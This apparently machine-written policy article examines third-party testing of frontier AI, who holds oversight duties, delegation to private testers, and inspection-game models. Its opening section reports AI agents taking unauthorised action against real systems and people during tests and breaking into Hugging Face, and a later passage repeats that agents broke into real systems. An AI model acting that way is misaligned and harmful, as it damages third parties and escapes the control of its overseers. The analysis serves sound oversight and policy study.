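# Third-party testing in AI safety regulation and who is responsible for oversight

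## What third-party testers do and what responsibility for oversight means

In third-party testing of artificial intelligence, an organisation that is part of neither the developer nor a regulator examines an AI model or the company that built it. The tester might put hard biology questions to a model before its release or read a company's security records. Most of this testing concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of capability. The testers include nonprofits, consultancies, university groups and state institutes without regulatory powers. Other industries have long relied on outsiders, such as accountants who check companies' books and laboratories that test consumer products. But an outside tester may do work that a government agency would otherwise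 do, and it is then easy to lose track of who had to ensure that the checks were done and who is accountable if they fail.

That difficulty became pressing in 2026. In July Britain's AI Security Institute, a state testing body, and two developers each published accounts of AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. By then OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Governments and companies responded by turning to outside testers. Nearly 30 countries backed a statement calling for independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's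 *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*; California passed laws on private verifiers, and six companies promised outside assessment in a White House Accord. In November OpenAI announced agreements with its first four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Few such organisations exist. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private verification of AI companies, estimated that there are a few dozen worldwide. Many of the prominent ones are nonprofits. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives already thought the existing groups were too close to the companies.

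### The four parties

In a hypothetical example, a developer called Alder has trained a model, Alder-3, that writes software and advises laboratory scientists. Alder wants to release it in six weeks, and an outside tester has agreed to examine it.

Alder knows far more about the model than anyone else. It holds the training data, its own test results and the records of odd behaviour, and it employs the people who can explain them. It may still misjudge the danger. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have a limited ability to foresee the outside risks of their systems, and that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Alder can release the model, delay it or restrict it. It wants to avoid a disaster but also to ship before its rivals, and these aims conflict when its safety staff ask for another two weeks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepted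 in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) that its own testing was insufficient because a single private company was making the decisions about itself.

The tester brings methods that Alder may lack, such as ways of getting dangerous answers out of a model that normally refuses. It may also know how rival models did on the same questions, but it knows little about Alder-3 beyond what Alder lets it see. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessors using a different method to check whether a developer's safety conclusion holds up. It also describes developers using them for extra expertise or for capacity in busy periods, and a tester hired for those reasons does little to check the developer's claims.

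Testers also have mixed incentives, because they need to be right to protect their reputation but need an invitation to get their next engagement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want the companies to let them back in. A tester can run its tests, write a report, publish it if the contract allows, or walk away, but it has little other leverage. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, NPR reported, although a voluntary standard among testers puts the time often needed at 20 or more.

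A government usually starts out knowing less about Alder-3 than the tester does. National security is the exception, because some of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons risk is classified, and Anthropic argued that only certain governments can test for it effectively. A government wants to protect the public and generally also wants a thriving AI industry. Unlike the tester, it can use legal force to demand records, fine Alder or forbid the release, but only if a statute gives it the power, and often none does. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None of the twenty except the EU placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample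 the power to act on their findings. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, so it is better evidence of other states' reach than of control in the countries where those models are built.

Users and the wider public know least and bear much of the harm. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, a game-theoretic paper from 2025, offers a compact way to see the user's problem. In the game that *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) sets out, users choose whether to trust an AI system, and developers choose whether to comply with safety rules. Users who trust a system gain a benefit *b* if developer and regulator have both done their part. If the developer has cut corners, users get ε × *b* instead, where ε is at most 1 and may be heavily negative. Suppose that people who stay away get nothing, and that users put the chance of compliance at *p*.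 Trust then pays on average when

*p* + (1 − *p*)ε > 0, that is, when *p* > −ε / (1 − ε).

If the unsafe version does twice as much damage as the safe version does good (ε = −2), users need to be more than two-thirds sure that the developer built the safe one. At ε = −9, they need to be more than 90 percent sure. Few users can work out *p* for themselves, so a credible tester helps by giving them grounds for an estimate. The game has no separate tester, and its payoffs leave out bystanders. Someone whose medical records leak because a stranger used Alder-3 never got to choose whether to trust it. Bystanders can vote, complain or sue, but mostly after the harm is done.

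### Evaluation, audit, certification and inspection

Writers use several overlapping terms for what third parties do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying. But each of these activities supports a different conclusion about Alder-3.

An evaluation measures what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a tester might ask people without laboratory training to plan a hazardous procedure, half of them with Alder-3 and half with only a web search, and compare how far each group gets. The British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), listed this kind of study among its methods, along with automated question sets, attempts by experts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of autonomous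 agents. If the group with Alder-3 completed twice as many steps, the tester would have learned something about the model, but not whether society should accept the risk.

An audit needs a standard or a claim to check against. Alder has stated publicly that two managers must approve any access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. An auditor samples access records, interviews engineers and reports whether staff followed the rule. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm through internal use or theft even if it is never released. They warn against judging the whole from one part, which they call an abstraction error. For example, Alder-3 could do well in every biology test while its weights are stored on a poorly secured server.

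Certification turns such a conclusion into a formal statement on which others can rely. A recognised body certifies that Alder meets a named standard for protecting model weights, until a stated date. A hospital buying the model can then ask for the certificate instead of reading the audit report. But buyers may read more into the certificate than the underlying work supports. Financial auditors call this problem the expectations gap. The public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors work to a narrower mandate. The problem is worse for AI because a change to the model can undo a sound conclusion within days or weeks. The AI Safety Institute declined to certify anything. It said it did not aim to designate any system "safe", and it did not warrant the accuracy of the feedback it gave developers.

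A government inspector may well run the same tests as a private tester, but the law lets the inspector compel a developer to cooperate, while the private tester needs the developer's consent. If an official from a safety agency demands the training records of Alder-3, Alder cannot choose the official or negotiate the scope, and a bad finding can lead to an order or a fine.

The terminology is not settled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" rather than "audit" for work that aims at continuous improvement, because "audit" suggests punishment after the fact. Readers who see any of these words in a law or a press release would do well to check what the third party examined and against what standard.

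### The three parts of oversight responsibility

"Responsibility for oversight" covers a duty to check, an obligation to explain and answer for the checking, and liability if it fails. These can easily fall on different parties, as the Alder case shows once something goes wrong, though people often speak as if one party held all three.

Suppose the tester finds that the safeguard against biological misuse fails in one in twenty determined attempts. Alder adds a filter, does not ask for a retest, and releases the model on schedule. Four months later, someone uses Alder-3 to cause serious harm.

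The duty to check lay first with Alder. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) gives developers the primary responsibility for evaluating their systems, because they know most about them and have most control over them, and gives governments responsibility for public safety. On that view, Alder kept its duty when it hired a tester to do the work. The tester took on the narrower duty of competently running the tests it had agreed to run. The government had a separate duty to ensure that someone was checking products capable of mass harm.

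Answering for the checking means explaining it to someone entitled to ask. The tester, for example, would have to explain why it tried the safeguard only in English, and Alder would have to explain why it skipped the retest. A minister might have to explain to a legislature why no agency had read the report. It matters who can ask, because if the contract keeps the report private, the tester answers only to Alder, the company it was checking, and the people who were harmed may never learn that anyone had found the fault.

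Liability concerns who pays for the harm. The injured people might sue Alder, and might also try to sue the tester or the state. Their chances would depend on local law. Liability need not fall on whoever has the duty to check. A legislature could shield Alder from some claims because it had passed an audit, yet still require it to keep its model safe. A tester can also do the checking but decline nearly all other responsibility. The AI Safety Institute, for example, wrote that it was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions" by the companies whose systems it evaluated.

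The power to stop a release is separate from all of these. In the story, the tester did the checking, Alder kept the duty to be safe, and the state kept whatever power it had to forbid the release. The arrangement is fragile because no one clearly did anything wrong until the end. Alder may treat the tester's involvement as reassurance, officials may treat it as a reason not to check for themselves, and the tester may assume that somebody will act on its report.

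### From adviser to licensed decision-maker

A tester's share of the regulator's role depends on the consequences of its verdict. If the verdict has no consequences, the tester is only an adviser, however skilled it is and however official its name sounds. If the verdict decides whether Alder may release the model, what standard Alder must meet or who is liable for harm, the tester is in substance regulating, even if it is a private charity with twenty staff.

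| Position | What depends on the verdict | Effect of a bad verdict on Alder-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Nothing in law | Alder may release the model anyway |
| Required reviewer | Alder must obtain a report and publish it or give it to officials | Alder, or an official, decides with the report in hand |
| Certifier with legal effect | A pass improves Alder's legal position, for instance by limiting its liability | Alder may release the model, at greater legal risk |
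| Licensed decision-maker | Release requires a pass from a body that the government has licensed | The release stops unless Alder fixes the fault or the government overrules the tester |

The British institute is an adviser and cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Brundage and colleagues credit the institute and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release, though the developers could have chosen not to fix them. OpenAI's November agreements give the developer even more control. In many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

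Certification with legal effect is the role most easily mistaken for advice, because developers volunteer for it. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described a proposal promoted by Fathom under which companies could voluntarily submit to private testing panels and gain some legal immunity by showing that they met safety standards. A panel's approval would partly decide whether an injured person could recover damages, a question normally left to legislatures and courts, so a lax panel would be worse for the public than no panel. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

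A tester can also gain control over the standard without being formally given it. If a statute requires "adequate" safeguards and officials accept whatever the tester calls adequate, the tester's checklist has become the rule. This can happen in any role with more authority than an adviser's.

A tester can also have more power than its formal role suggests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "release gate regulation", in which independent bodies test a model and a regulator then decides whether to authorise its deployment. Formally, the tester is only a required reviewer. But unless the regulator employs people who can question the tests and order more of them, it will probably follow the tester's judgement, and the tester will in effect decide whether the model is deployed.

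## When governments test AI themselves and when they delegate

A government that wants to know how dangerous Alder-3 is can employ its own testers or supervise outside ones. The choice affects who sees the results, who has to explain them, and how much expertise the state needs. Delegating may reduce the need for expertise less than one would expect.

### Arguments for and against delegating

The main argument for delegating is that few people can test a frontier model well, and private employers can usually pay them more than a ministry can. A private tester also avoids civil-service hiring rules and can try a new method without waiting for a procurement round. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes the resources of public bodies as inflexible and those of auditors chosen by the companies as flexible.

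Lower pay may not stop governments from hiring skilled AI testers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has drawn top technical staff into government despite offering lower salaries, and that safety nonprofits around the world now use its testing tools. Delegating testing to private firms does not by itself create more experts. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theoretic study of private AI regulators, does not settle whether developers' staff would quit to found such firms. If few did, governments and private testers would be hiring from the same small pool.

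Governments can also delegate part of a test. In October 2026, Scale AI released a 600-question chemistry test that it had built with the US government's AI testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions cover chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models and found that the models usually answered even when they identified a question as having dangerous uses. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them in training. The government gained a test without having to write every question, and it can still run the test and judge the results itself.

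The first reason for a government to test AI itself is secrecy. Some weapons tests require classified knowledge, and test results can be dangerous too, because a report on how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to an attacker. A government can give private staff security clearances, but it has to decide whom to trust and then monitor them.

Public accountability is another reason for governments to test AI themselves, because legislators can question a minister about a failed test more easily than they can question a private firm about a confidential contract. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that the US road safety agency crash-tests cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards. But a government can also keep its tests secret, and the same article reports that the American AI testing centre has stopped publishing its research.

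Private testers depend on developers for repeat business and for access to their AI systems. A taxpayer-funded government tester does not need the business, but it still needs the developer's consent unless the law lets it demand access.

### Regulatory intermediaries

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) offers a general political science model of these arrangements, with three parties instead of the usual regulator and company. A regulator (R) makes a rule to change the behaviour of a target (T), and an intermediary (I) helps put the rule into effect. In the Alder case, a safety agency would be R, the outside tester would be I, and Alder would be T.

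In this RIT model, a regulator uses an intermediary to obtain something it lacks or could only provide at greater cost, such as expertise or the staff and access needed for fieldwork. The regulator may also need independence or legitimacy, so a government with plenty of experts might still use outsiders. If Alder suspects officials of favouring a rival, or the public suspects them of favouring Alder, people may find an outsider's report more credible.

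Besides measuring, intermediaries usually interpret the rule, advise the target on how to comply, monitor its compliance and tell the regulator how the rule should change. Abbott and colleagues note that an intermediary with wide discretion over a vague rule can become a secondary regulator. A tester could take on this role by using its own checklist to decide which safeguards count as "adequate".

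The model also broadens the idea of capture, which usually means that a company dominates its regulator. Alder might find it easier to dominate the tester, particularly if it pays the tester and can threaten to replace it. The tester might in turn dominate the agency, because it knows more about the tests. Inspection firms in other industries have urged regulators to adopt rules that can be checked from documents, since desk audits cost the firms less than field visits. AI testers might favour automated question sets over months of work inside a company for the same reason. The agency could also dominate the tester and use it to appear active. If the agency and the tester monitor each other, Alder has to capture both, which is much harder.

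Credit-rating agencies are a warning to governments that rely on an intermediary's judgment. Governments wrote private credit ratings into the rules on how much capital banks must hold. The agencies made huge profits, and after the financial crisis many people thought they had favoured private interests and failed badly.

The RIT model is more useful for finding weak points in an arrangement than for choosing between arrangements, because it doesn't specify how much expertise or independence is enough. *Enriching the RIT framework*, a later article by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, stresses the importance of how intermediaries are selected and who selects them.

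### The regulatory market

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed letting the developer choose, within limits that the state sets. Their scheme, which they developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), has four steps.

1. The government decides what outcome it wants and leaves the method open. For example, it might say that a model must not give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, without naming any test or safeguard.
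2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. To get a licence, each has to show that its approach achieves the government's outcome.
3. It obliges Alder to buy regulatory services from one of them. Alder can compare their prices and efficiency, choose one and later switch. The chosen firm then regulates Alder directly.
4. It tests the private regulators themselves. If one fails, the government can suspend its licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

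Clark and Hadfield want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because their licences are meant to hold them all to the same standard of protection. Competition should then reward cheaper and faster methods, and officials would not need to write technical rules that may soon be out of date.

Suppose one licensed firm tests models for eight weeks, another tests them for two, and both claim to achieve the outcome. Alder chooses the two-week firm. If that firm has invented a better method, the market is working as intended. If it is cutting corners, Alder has little reason to complain, and the first firm will lose customers until it cuts corners too. The scheme therefore depends on whether the government can tell these cases apart.

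Officials could count car crashes, but disasters from frontier AI should be much rarer, so officials would learn little from counting them. If the government accepts one disaster per hundred years on average, a private regulator that exactly meets this target has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without a disaster (*e*^−0.1). One that allows five times the permitted risk still has about a 61 percent chance (*e*^−0.5), so ten years without a disaster would barely help officials distinguish the two. Officials would have to judge private regulators by their tests, which would require them to know a good deal about testing.

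*Both eyes open* also assumes a government powerful enough to make every company that wants to deploy advanced AI work with at least one regulator. It proposes paying private regulators to be vigilant, but this cannot help if developers are free to operate without a regulator.

### How nine industries divide the work

Unlike Clark and Hadfield, who designed a new system, Stein and colleagues studied existing ones. They started with sectors that the United States, the European Union and Britain class as critical infrastructure, kept those where patents indicated especially fast innovation, and picked a typical product or security system in each. Eight of the nine resulting regimes were American: aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth was the EU's regime for large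 online platforms.

Stein and colleagues rated each industry high, medium or low on up to seven factors, including the harm that outsiders could suffer and the cost of verifying a company's claims. They then turned the ratings into scores from 3 to 1 and averaged them. Some of the measures are crude. For example, they measured public concern about an industry's risks by counting news search results. The table shows the averages for the seven industries for which they also estimated how many people the public body employs on auditing. The last column adjusts those numbers to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion.

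| Regime | Average score | Public auditing staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.7 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.4 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.3 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 1.9 | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Securities | 1.5 | 30 | under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | under 30 | under 30 |
| Accounting | 1.4 | under 30 | under 30 |

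Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where "criticality" was high and a few companies dominated the market. Stein and colleagues use "criticality" to mean severe potential harm to outsiders, uncertain risks, sensitive information and costly verification. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while officials assess the auditors.

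From these cases they derived a three-step procedure for deciding who should audit:

1. Judge how critical the audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. Auditors whom the company selects are acceptable only if people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.
2. Work out who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits favours private firms, provided that the work does not require sensitive information.
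3. Choose the type of auditor that has the qualities identified in the first two steps.

Stein and colleagues would involve public bodies directly in testing advanced AI when the tests concern critical risks such as national security, use sensitive information and need "grey-box" or "white-box" access, meaning a partial or full view of a model's internal workings. They would leave most audits of governance and security to private firms under public oversight, and perhaps also standard question sets that need only an ordinary user's access. If AI remains highly critical and its market highly concentrated, they estimate that a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of public auditing staff, because a single threat might take up to a dozen people to investigate. They call this a first, simplistic estimate.

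The study supports its recommendations only weakly. Stein and colleagues assumed that oversight works better when the auditor's qualities suit the risk, but they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked. Direct public involvement has not prevented failures in aviation or medical devices. The scores are too imprecise to show which industry AI should copy. Advanced AI scored anywhere from 1.7 to 2.9, so it could rank below power-grid cybersecurity or above nuclear cybersecurity. Since the study, agents have broken into Hugging Face and other real systems, which strengthens the case for a score in the upper part of that range, at least for cyber risks.

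### Two tests of Alder

The procedure gives fairly clear answers in easy cases. Suppose a government wants to know whether Alder-3 could help a hostile state design a nuclear weapon. The audit is critical because the potential harm is enormous, the correct answers are classified, and no standard test exists. Efficiency is harder to judge. Weapons laboratories have the physicists and the classified information, but Alder's engineers know how to get the best performance out of its model. Stein and colleagues suggest an integrated team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the developer for such work. Officials would write the questions and judge the answers, while Alder's engineers would help run the model on a secure system. Alder should not see the answer key or choose the experts.

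Suppose Alder has promised to log every serious safety incident and send it to a named executive within two days. An auditor would sample the logs, compare timestamps and interview a few employees. Auditors have done similar work in other industries for decades, and nothing in the records would help anyone build a weapon. There may also be many such audits, since any company can make promises like this. Private firms are well suited to these audits, provided a public body accredits them and penalises poor work.

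Many tests fall between these two. An audit of who may access Alder-3's weights can involve both routine paperwork and an attempt to break into the server. Thieves could use a report of a successful break-in to steal the weights, so that part of the work may belong with the state even if a private firm does the rest.

### What the British and American institutes do now

Stein and colleagues recommend hundreds of public auditors with guaranteed access for critical risks, which neither Britain nor the United States has. Britain comes closer in its ability to test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But the institute works under voluntary agreements and cannot compel a company to share a model.

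This became a practical problem in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The British institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described the institute as resuming testing after an American block, though ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely.

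Narayan also promised stronger protections. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the government then tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In mid-November the government's AI testing institute was still relying on companies' goodwill, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British regulation. Britain might struggle to enforce such powers against American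 companies if the US government objected.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department and until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Associated Press reports that it has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and no permanent head. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute its findings, which in the RIT model would mean that the regulator had captured its own tester. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

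CAISI shares the work with the security agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, directs agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order says this part of it cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

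The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch its mistakes. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. If this worked, the government could delegate part of even a classified test, but only to bodies it already funds and supervises.

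### Could a state that polices testers do the testing itself?

Delegating testing because the state lacks expertise is somewhat circular. To license good testers and remove bad ones, officials have to recognise a bad test, which may take much the same expertise as running a good one. If so, a state that lacks the expertise to test models itself also lacks the expertise to police the testing market.

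One reply is that checking a sample takes fewer people than testing everything. Suppose that an agency needs *F* staff to be able to test at all, including people who can design tests and maintain secure systems. There are *n* evaluations a year, and each takes *v* staff-years. Testing everything then takes *F* + *nv* staff. If private firms do the evaluations, the agency repeats a share *s* of them and needs *m* more staff to run the licensing, for a total of *F* + *snv* + *m*. Delegation saves

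(1 − *s*)*nv* − *m*.

Suppose each evaluation takes 2 staff-years (12 people for two months), *F* is 50, *m* is 30, and the agency repeats one evaluation in ten. With 100 evaluations a year, the agency needs 250 staff to test everything itself and 100 to supervise others. With 20 evaluations, it needs 90 to test and 84 to supervise, so delegation saves only 6 staff. These numbers are invented, but they show that the reply to the circularity objection depends heavily on the number of evaluations. Few companies build frontier models, and Stein and colleagues think there may be few enough audits for public bodies to be closely involved in the critical ones. The objection is therefore strongest for the most dangerous tests and weakest for routine audits of many companies.

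The calculation assumes that a supervisor needs the same core staff *F* as a tester. If a supervisor could manage with fewer, delegation would save more. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies employ fewer people where they only oversee private auditors, and that overseers can rely more on generalists. But those industries were also less critical, so the smaller staff may reflect easier work. In several industries, including aviation and healthcare, officials learned from years of access to companies' information. This led to more standardised guidelines and, over time, to private auditors taking over some of the work. If AI follows the same path, a government that delegates everything at the start may never learn enough to supervise well.

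Spot checks also work better on reports that found a weakness than on reports that found none. An official can check a reported way around Alder-3's safeguards by trying it, but to check a report that found nothing, the official has to repeat the search. Lax testers will mostly report finding nothing. Officials could catch them by planting a known weakness in a copy of a model and seeing which testers found it, but they would need a developer's help.

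To help decide whether spot-checking is enough, a government could have private firms carry out 30 evaluations and then have a large public team repeat all 30 without seeing the firms' results. Meanwhile, a small public team would check a random sample of the evaluations, including a few with planted weaknesses. If the small team identified most of the firms that the large team judged unreliable, using a fraction of the staff, the case for spot-checking would be strong. If it missed them, or needed nearly as many specialists, the state might as well do the critical tests itself. The government would have to repeat the comparison after some years, because a team that only reviews other people's work may gradually lose the ability to tell when that work is bad.

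## How inspection changes what developers and regulators do

An inspection can be useful even when it finds nothing, because a developer that expects one has a reason to follow the rules. But inspectors also respond to developers, and will be tempted to check less often if a developer has followed the rules for years. Game theorists began studying this interaction in the 1960s, in work on arms control and disarmament. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications of this work to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

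### The inspection game

Suppose Alder can save an amount *c* by skipping a safety measure. An inspector has to decide whether to inspect without knowing whether Alder skipped it. An inspection costs *k* and finds an existing violation with probability *d* (the detection rate). If the inspector finds a violation, Alder pays a fine *F*. If a violation goes undetected, the inspector suffers a loss *D*, such as embarrassment or a cancelled contract, which may be much smaller than the harm to the public.

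Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always inspects and the expected fine is large enough, Alder complies, so the inspections waste money. If the inspector therefore stops, Alder cuts safety, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a general version of this problem with imperfect detection. Its only equilibrium is mixed, meaning both sides choose at random, so inspections and violations both happen some of the time.

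Each side's probability has to leave the other side indifferent between its two options. If the inspector inspects with probability *q*, Alder gains *c* by cutting safety and pays *F* with probability *qd*. It is indifferent when

*c* = *qdF*, that is, when *q* = *c* / (*dF*).

If Alder cuts safety with probability *p*, an inspector who stays at home loses *pD* on average. An inspector who goes pays *k* and still misses some violations, for an average loss of *k* + *p*(1 − *d*)*D*. These are equal when

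*p* = *k* / (*dD*).

Suppose *c* is 10, *F* is 50, *d* is 0.5, *k* is 2 and *D* is 40. The table shows the equilibrium for these values and for three changes to them, made one at a time.

| Case | Chance of inspection | Chance of a violation | Chance of an undetected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| Inspector's loss *D* falls from 40 to 10 | 40% | 40% | 32% |
| Fine *F* rises from 50 to 100 | 20% | 10% | 9% |
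| Detection rate *d* rises from 0.5 to 1 | 20% | 5% | 4% |

In the second row, Alder violates four times as often, even though it saves the same amount by cutting safety and faces the same fine. This is because violations have to be just common enough to make inspecting worthwhile for the inspector. An inspector who stands to lose 40 will inspect when the chance of a violation is 10 percent, but one who stands to lose 10 will not inspect until the chance reaches 40 percent. If the harm to the public is 40 in both cases, the public's average loss from undetected violations rises from 3.2 to 12.8. The inspector's average loss, including the cost of inspecting, stays at 4, so the inspector has no reason to object.

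The larger fine in the third row makes Alder more cautious at first. The inspector then finds fewer violations and inspects less, until cutting safety is as attractive to Alder as it was before. In the end, there are half as many inspections and the same number of violations, and slightly more of those violations go undetected. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) states the general rule that the opponent's payoffs entirely determine how often a player chooses each option in equilibrium.

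Fines still matter. With the starting values, any fine below 20 fails to deter Alder even if the inspector always inspects, so raising the fine from 15 to 50 makes a large difference. Similarly, an inspector who stands to lose less than 4 never inspects.

The result also depends on the inspector being free to inspect less often. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over many periods. It finds that if the inspector commits in advance to a random schedule, the inspected party obeys the law as long as inspections remain. In the Alder example, an inspector committed to inspecting slightly more than 40 percent of the time would deter every violation, at an average cost of about 0.8 instead of 4. A larger fine would then be useful, because doubling it would halve the number of inspections needed.

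The commitment to inspect is hard to keep. Once Alder complies, each inspection looks like a waste, and an agency short of money will want to skip some. A statute could set the inspection rate, but it could not easily make the inspector look carefully. The inspector needs some stake in the result to do that, and payment rules are one way to create it.

### Users, developers and regulators

The simple game treats the inspector's stake as a given number. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) explores where that stake might come from by modelling populations of users, developers and regulators. The regulators are self-interested, like the private audit firms to which a government might delegate enforcement, so the results are relevant to third-party testers as well as government agencies.

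In each round, a user, a developer and a regulator meet, each from a separate population. The user adopts the AI system or does not, the developer builds a safe or an unsafe system, and the regulator enforces the rules or cuts corners. Over time, members of each population copy peers who earn more. Unlike the mixed equilibrium of the simple game, this evolutionary game does not require anyone to be perfectly rational.

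As before, *c* is the cost of safety, *F* the penalty and *k* the cost of enforcement. The user gets *b* from a safe system and ε × *b* from an unsafe one, as in the earlier trust calculation. The developer earns *B* from a sale. The regulator receives funding *R* when a user adopts the system, pays *v* to punish a violator, and may get a government reward *r* for catching one. A regulator that enforces always catches an unsafe developer. The table gives the payoffs when the user adopts the system.

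| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | *b* | *B* − *c* | *R* − *k* |
| Safe | Cuts corners | *b* | *B* − *c* | *R* |
| Unsafe | Enforces | ε × *b* | *B* − *F* | *R* − *k* − *v* + *r* |
| Unsafe | Cuts corners | ε × *b* | *B* | *R* |

If the user does not adopt the AI system, the developer makes no sales and the regulator receives no funding, but a safe developer has still spent *c* and an enforcing regulator has still spent *k*.

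Without the reward, regulators are always better off not enforcing the rules, because enforcement costs them *k*, plus *v* for each violator, and they receive the funding *R* either way. All regulators end up not enforcing, and developers stop paying for safety because no one will punish them. Users still adopt an unsafe system if it is of some use (ε > 0), but adopt nothing if it is harmful. A heavier penalty makes no difference, because no regulator imposes it.

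A reward for catching violators helps somewhat. Let *x* be the share of users who adopt and *y* the share of developers who are safe. Enforcement now pays when

*x*(1 − *y*)(*r* − *v*) > *k*.

Alalawi and colleagues found that the populations could cycle. When unsafe developers appear, regulators start enforcing to collect the rewards, and developers become safe. The rewards then disappear, regulators stop enforcing, and unsafe developers return. In one set of runs, *c* and *k* were both 0.5, and *F* and *r* − *v* were both 1.5. If all users adopt AI, the balance point for these values is a third of regulators enforcing and a third of developers unsafe. The formulas for this balance point are those of the inspection game, with the reward net of punishment costs replacing the inspector's stake. If unsafe systems harmed users, the reward was not enough, and nobody adopted AI in simulations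 with 100 members in each population.

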